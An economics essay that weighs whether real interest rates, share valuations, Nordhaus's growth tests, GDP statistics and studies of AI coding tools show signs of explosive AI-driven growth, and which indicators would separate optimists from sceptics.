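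Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, studied why the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail without temporary shocks, has risen by roughly one percentage point in the United States since 2020. Over the three-day windows around 26 AI releases, their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. They call the rise a puzzle. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of it, and news from the Federal Reserve explained none.

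Three days may be too short for investors to work out what a new model means, and they also learn about AI in many other ways. Still, the fact that real rates and AI optimism rose in the same years is not enough to show that the optimism caused the rise in rates.

### Real yields in late 2026

Real yields were high in late 2026 by the standards of the past two decades. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports a ten-year real yield of 2.92% for 16 November, based on Treasury data. Three days later, the government sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), a German market report.

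A similar report, *US-Anleihen* (2026), gives the yields for 23 November.

| Maturity | Real yield |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.58% |
| 10 years | 2.78% |
| 30 years | 3.19% |

The ten-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year. Yields on longer bonds are more useful here because they reflect the return investors require for lending in the distant future. Yields of 3.19% on a 30-year bond and 2.78% on a ten-year bond imply a real rate of about 3.4% for the 20 years from 2036 to 2056. If investors were sure of 30% growth throughout those years, that rate would be 31% under the Ramsey rule with curvature at 1.

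So investors as a group are clearly not expecting decades of explosive growth. It is much harder to tell whether the increase of one point reflects a slightly higher chance of it, because several other forces were pushing yields up:

**Monetary policy.** Expectations of tighter monetary policy could also raise real yields. American consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October 2026, and *US-Inflationsanleihen* reports that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in the ten days to 16 November, according to EconoTimes. That is more than twice the average movement around an AI release, and long-run growth prospects are unlikely to have changed much in ten days. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in real yields, so inflation expectations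 do not explain most of the rise, though monetary policy still could.

Borrowing to build data centres raises interest rates even if the data centres never make the economy grow faster. In August, Zhitong Finance linked a 30-year real yield above 3% to bond sales by governments and AI companies. Large technology companies had issued more than $300 billion of bonds by May, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compared the effect to an increase of more than 10% in the supply of long-term government bonds.

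The economist Tyler Cowen predicts that an AI boom would raise real interest rates for a long time, but he forecasts only about half a percentage point of extra growth.

Central bankers also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates, though neither side's argument depends on explosive growth. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, because companies will invest more and households that expect higher wages will save less. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, and former governor Stephen Miran argue that AI lowers costs and inflation, which allows lower interest rates.

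Real yields have also been higher before. The ten-year yield reached a record 4.41% in January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom, and no lasting acceleration in growth followed.

### Why high share prices need not mean fast growth

Share index levels alone are weak evidence about growth, and so are the high valuations of individual AI companies. At the end of November 2026, the S&P 500 index of large American companies stood at 7,302 and the Nasdaq 100, which technology companies dominate, at 26,721, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026).

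A company's high market value doesn't show that investors expect explosive growth, partly because even an enormous company is small compared with the world economy. If investors want a yearly profit of 5% on what they pay, a company worth $5 trillion needs to earn $250 billion a year, about a quarter of one percent of world output. It could earn that much by taking business from other companies or by replacing workers, without total output growing any faster than usual.

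Faster growth across the whole economy also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. A simple formula for a share price shows how much this matters:

price = next year's payout ÷ (discount rate − growth rate of payouts)

The discount rate is the return that investors require. Suppose a company will pay out $4 per share next year, investors require 8%, and they expect payouts to grow by 4% a year indefinitely. The share is worth $100. If investors came to expect growth of 6% and still required 8%, the share would be worth $200.

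| Who grows faster | Discount rate | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Only this company | 8% | $200 |
| The whole economy, curvature 0.5 | 9% | $133 |
| The whole economy, curvature 1 | 10% | $100 |
| The whole economy, curvature 2 | 12% | $67 |

The share price doubles if only this company does better, but it may not rise if everyone does. Chow and colleagues cite one estimate that implies a curvature of 10, at which faster growth would make share prices fall sharply. High prices for AI shares are therefore easier to explain if investors expect AI companies to outgrow the rest of the economy.

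Other problems make share prices even harder to interpret. AI that caused human extinction would make shares worthless, so investors' fear of extinction lowers prices while their hope for growth raises them. A government might also take over the company that builds such powerful AI, or that company might not be publicly traded.

Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter in which technology companies' spending on AI implies that they expect fast GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. But a company may also spend heavily because it fears losing customers to a rival. In their own tests, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to AI releases in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia.

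### Could investors expect explosive growth without high interest rates?

Investors may not have considered explosive growth from AI. Few bond traders follow AI research closely, and none has seen a frontier economy grow by 30% a year. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet reflected in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

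A small group of well-informed investors who expect explosive growth has less reason to bet on it, and less power to correct prices in so large a market, than the efficient market hypothesis suggests. They could bet against 30-year bonds. If the real yield rose from 3.2% to 6.2%, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years would lose more than half its value, so the bet would pay well. But they might have to pay to keep the bet open for many years before other investors agreed with them. If they held it until growth took off, the profit would arrive when they were already rich and needed it least. If they feared extinction instead, they would earn nothing by waiting for proof.

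The gains might also go to people who own capital, in which case the effect on interest rates depends on details that nobody can yet observe. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households whose share of the future AI workforce depends on how much wealth they hold when the technology arrives. In that model, interest rates rise substantially before the technology arrives. But Andrews and Farboodi describe a 2026 model by Maresca in which AI raises growth and lowers the interest rate on safe bonds, because the households that buy those bonds miss out on the gains.

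New goods create another difficulty. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The Ramsey rule assumes that extra money matters less to people as they get richer, which is reasonable if growth brings more of what they already buy. But if people expected AI to produce a treatment by 2045 that slows ageing and costs $50,000 a year, they would have a strong reason to save for it now. Chow and colleagues accept that fast growth might not raise interest rates at all if new goods kept extra money valuable enough, although the prospect of extinction still would.

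Despite these objections, yields are still some evidence of what investors expect. If nearly all investors expected explosive growth soon, it would be a strange coincidence for other forces to hold real rates close to 3%. But the objections do make any probability inferred from a yield less reliable, especially if that probability is small.

### Which movements in rates would be informative

A large rise in real interest rates for the 2040s and 2050s would be meaningful evidence that investors had begun to expect explosive growth or a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of one explosive decade raised the 30-year yield by about two percentage points. An increase of that size would be more convincing if five-year yields stayed where they were, since central banks mostly affect shorter-term rates. It should also appear in several countries at once and last for months, without a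 matching jump in government or corporate borrowing. Surveys of bond investors could then help show whether they expected explosive growth or a catastrophe.

Another one-point rise in yields like the one in the year to November 2026 would be weak evidence about growth, because monetary policy and heavy borrowing could easily account for it. A fall of a tenth of a point after a new model comes out is even weaker evidence, since economists don't yet agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields. A surge in AI shares would also be weak evidence if long-term real rates stayed near 3%, because that would suggest that investors expect a few companies to do extremely well in an economy that grows at about its usual pace.

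## Economic data that would separate the two views

Bond yields reflect what investors expect. Some statistics that record what has already happened should also change before growth becomes explosive. William Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Yale, proposed several of these early signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) and checked them against American data. He defines a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, so his tests concern explosive growth, not infinite output.

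### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus divides the economy's inputs into information capital, meaning computers and software, and everything else. Growth is then

output growth = s × growth of information capital + (1 − s) × growth of everything else

Here s is information capital's share of income, and growth in information capital includes improvements in quality. The table uses hypothetical growth rates of 20% a year for information capital and 1% for everything else.

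| Information capital's share of income | Output growth per year |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 16.2% |

Computing can therefore improve very quickly for decades and barely affect total growth. Growth speeds up only if the share rises, which requires an elasticity of substitution above one. In a simulation Nordhaus ran with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth passes 20% once capital's share of income reaches about 80%. Hanson points out in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the pace of innovation never changes.

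Nordhaus (2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives these results for the United States.

| Statistic | Sign of coming explosive growth | What Nordhaus found | When growth would pass 20% if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | About 1, too uncertain to tell | – |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | – |
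| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Rising by almost half a point a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital per unit of output | Rising faster and faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if official figures miss gains from computing | No broad rise | – |

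He also examined 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. Products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 points a year. An Effective Altruism Forum thread, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists two further tests. Capital should become very cheap as explosive growth approaches, but outside computing its price was falling slowly. Wage growth should speed up, but it was slowing.

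Newer figures don't change the picture much. Jones and Tonetti's sources put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, which would change the first result from unclear to negative. TFP growth in American private business averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Furman sees signs of a gain from AI, but they are still debatable. Capital's share of private business income was 42% in 2023 and would reach 80% in about 2104 at Nordhaus's rate of increase. Information technology's share of income is still below its late-1990s level in a chart by Jones that runs to 2025. All of this favours the sceptics, except the slow rise in capital's share.

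These results are weaker evidence about AI that could replace workers altogether, because economists estimate the elasticity from machines that took over only some of workers' tasks. Nordhaus explains that full replacement is different because going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, while going from one to none raises it without limit.

The projected dates also assume that automation continues at a steady pace. If AI that could do most jobs appeared in 2035, capital's share of income might still be normal in 2034. One commenter in the forum thread objects that Nordhaus relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very particular model of technological change. The commenter still counts the tests as evidence against a singularity soon, and would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50% based on economic arguments alone.

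Two of the statistics, capital's share of income and capital per unit of output, don't match the theory well. Capital's share includes rent from houses and royalties from minerals, but s in the model covers only information capital. Nordhaus accepts that housing or measurement errors may explain much of the share's rise. Capital per unit of output would stay constant in the AK model even at 30% growth, because each dollar of capital keeps producing the same amount.

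### Why GDP growth is a slow test

GDP growth would take years to separate the two views, though it is the most obvious measure to watch. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists and other groups to forecast US growth, both overall and assuming a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The pooled overall forecasts have a median of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1.49 points. Under the rapid scenario, the median is 3.38% and the standard deviation is 1.98 points.

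A rough approximation, which is not part of the survey, treats both sets of forecasts as normal curves and compares their heights at a given growth rate. The last column starts from the 14% chance economists gave the rapid scenario.

| Average growth over five years | Odds in favour of the rapid scenario | Chance of the rapid scenario, starting from 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.7 to 1 | 10% |
| 4% | 1.2 to 1 | 16% |
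| 5% | 2.2 to 1 | 26% |
| 6% | 4.9 to 1 | 45% |
| 8% | 45 to 1 | 88% |

Five years of 4% growth should hardly change anyone's mind about AI. Growth of 8% would be strong evidence of very capable AI, though the 45 to 1 ratio for 8% is much less reliable than the 1.2 to 1 ratio for 4%. The calculation assumes a normal curve, under which 8% growth is nearly impossible without very capable AI, but recovery from a deep slump could also produce it. The calculation also doesn't account for the chance of rapid progress already included in the overall forecasts.

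Normal year-to-year variation in growth makes the test even slower. If growth typically differs from its trend by two percentage points in any one year, and each year's deviation is independent, a five-year average would still typically be off by about 0.9 points, which is as large as the gap between the two medians.

An investment boom can look like an acceleration in growth, too. Suppose spending on data centres rises from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, nobody cuts other spending, and American firms supply everything. Growth is then about one percentage point higher that year. To add another point the next year, spending has to reach 3%. If it stays at 2%, it adds almost nothing, and if it falls back to 1%, it takes a point off growth. In practice the effect is smaller, because the United States imports much of the equipment.

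A boom in data-centre construction can also improve two of Nordhaus's test results by raising capital per unit of output and information capital's share of all capital, even if the data centres never make money. TFP is a better guide because it excludes the contribution of extra capital, but for the same reason it could miss explosive growth that came from building more AI workers.

Output per dollar of capital would help separate the two views when investment is very high. If capital grew by 15% in a year and output by 3%, output per dollar of capital would fall by about 10%, which would suggest a bubble or a long delay before the investment raises output. If both grew by 15% a year for five years, labor would no longer be limiting growth in the usual way.

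### What GDP misses

Some technologists think growth has already sped up and the statistics don't show it. Nordhaus cites Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who argued in 2015 that official figures didn't capture an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley.

Nordhaus replies that this can matter only for things consumers use directly. If a free AI tool helps an airline fill more seats, statisticians may record nothing for the tool, but they still count the extra passengers. The benefits of badly measured business software should therefore show up as rising productivity in the industries that use it. Nordhaus looked for this in the last test in his table and found no broad rise.

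Consumer services are harder to measure. Suppose a chatbot gives someone free legal advice that used to cost $300. If statisticians treat it as the same service at a lower price, real output doesn't fall. If they leave out the chatbot's advice, GDP falls by $300 although the client is no worse off.

Measurement errors would have to be very large to hide explosive growth. If digital services for consumers make up 2.5% of GDP and statisticians understate their growth by 10 percentage points a year, the error lowers measured GDP growth by only 0.25 points. Free AI doctors would be a bigger problem, because health care makes up roughly 18% of American GDP, according to AI Frontiers. Surveys of people's health and the care they receive would then be a useful check on the GDP figures.

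### Software, where AI has gone furthest

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts disagree more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it will arrive. The most useful evidence therefore comes from work that AI already does well, and software is the best example.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers at the same time the previous year. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, to agents that work on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them at each stage of the work, from first to last.

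| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for colleagues to review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks from 17-fold to 30% as the work gets closer to something people can use. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. At that elasticity, if writing code and the human work that follows it each accounted for half the cost of a release, unlimited free code would raise the number of releases by only 26%.

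Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps have been released since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracts hardly any users. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people need time to find them, and the data can't show which. The same thing seems to have happened with books. A study that Demirer and colleagues cite found that AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality declined.

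These results support Jones and Tonetti's weak-links view. Software is about 2% of American output, so 30% more of it would add only about 0.6% to GDP, even if the extra releases were as valuable as the old ones. But the data leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company, is more encouraging for the optimists. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025.

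AI probably accounts for only part of that increase. He and colleagues' main estimate, which allows for company-wide changes, is a 1.46-fold gain at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at 14 to 18%, and one result isn't statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows as people use the tools more. Pull requests also became larger, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

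The company's weak link was review. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. Machines then took over much of this work:

- The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.
- The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

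The share of changes developers later had to undo didn't rise. Spending on the main AI tool grew from $42 to $856 per developer per month, but that is still only about $19 per pull request.

So a weak link appeared and the company automated much of it within months. We would expect this from Coey's objection to Jones and Tonetti's model, because a bottleneck gives companies a reason to invest in removing it. But reviewing code is an unusually easy bottleneck to automate, since it involves no physical work and needs no licence. The company was also an ideal place to use AI, because it didn't limit how much developers could use. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer projects but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Counts of undone changes would also miss problems that take years to appear, such as code that nobody understands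 well enough to repair.

Companies disagree about how much code humans should review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the extra reviewing can tire developers and lead them to skim or skip reviews. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." If such companies sold reliable software for several years, human review would no longer look essential, but having to bring reviewers back after serious failures would favour the sceptics.

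### Which early signs to watch

AI Frontiers proposes a set of indicators for the wider economy, which vary a good deal in quality. In May 2026 it judged that the sceptics were "winning on points", because pay gaps between occupations weren't narrowing, adoption was slow and scientific productivity hadn't picked up.

Under the pay test, if AI can handle only easy tasks, copywriters' wages should fall while those of nurses and teachers hold up. If pay gaps narrow across many occupations as AI spreads, AI must be mastering hard tasks too. But wages don't reliably show how much of a job AI can do. Jones points out that radiologists are more numerous and better paid today than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them. Automating three quarters of a job can raise pay because the remaining quarter becomes more valuable, but automating the whole job lowers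 pay. Wages could therefore rise for years and then fall suddenly, which makes them a poor early warning.

Employment data are also hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute cites an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it was not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI.

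Adoption in regulated industries such as health care is a better indicator, because it tests whether rules and liability hold AI back. AI Frontiers reports that Census Bureau data show AI use below 10% in most sectors. Korinek and colleagues use a Census figure of 18% of all firms, which is hard to reconcile with the lower numbers unless a few sectors are far ahead or AI Frontiers used older data. Either way, most firms don't yet use AI, which supports the sceptics' view of the present but is weak evidence about the 2030s.

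These surveys would be more useful if they measured how much work AI does without supervision. A hospital that uses AI to suggest diagnoses and one that lets it read scans alone both count as adopters, but only the second no longer needs a doctor to check each scan. Hospitals, banks and law firms could also publish figures like the software company's 32% for changes that no person reviewed.

Patents per research dollar are a weak indicator. The 40-year rise that Fort and colleagues found brought no lasting acceleration in growth, so this test would have wrongly signaled one throughout that period. AI will also make patent applications cheaper to write, and the extra patents could be like the extra apps. The success rate of clinical trials, which AI Frontiers also suggests, is harder to inflate because a drug has to work in patients.

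Three other measures would give a clearer early answer. One is output per worker in activities that companies claim to have fully automated. Suppose a driverless taxi company grows from 1,000 cars to 10,000. If its staff of remote operators, cleaners and mechanics grows from 500 to 5,000, it has replaced its drivers but still needs as many of these workers per car as before. If the staff grows only to 600, each worker supports about eight times as many cars. If the second result appeared in several industries, it would suggest that investment can increase output without many more people, which is the central claim of the case for explosive growth.

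The cost of former weak links should keep rising, because of Baumol's cost disease, for as long as people have to do the work. If the price of rewiring a house or caring for someone overnight fell by half relative to average wages within five years, and the amount of such work rose, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view. The amount matters because a price can also fall when fewer people want the service. If these prices kept climbing while AI made office work almost free, that would support Jones and Tonetti's model.

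The most important sign of lasting acceleration would be research results that rise with computing power while the number of researchers stays the same. AI Frontiers makes this its key threshold for automated invention. The results must be useful, such as drugs that pass trials or batteries that work in cars, because AI can produce unlimited candidates. Suppose several drug companies doubled their computing power three times without hiring more scientists. If the number of successful drugs per year also rose several-fold, research would no longer depend on the supply of people. If it barely changed, human judgement or slow experiments would still be limiting progress. Drug trials take years, so evidence would probably come sooner from materials and chip design.
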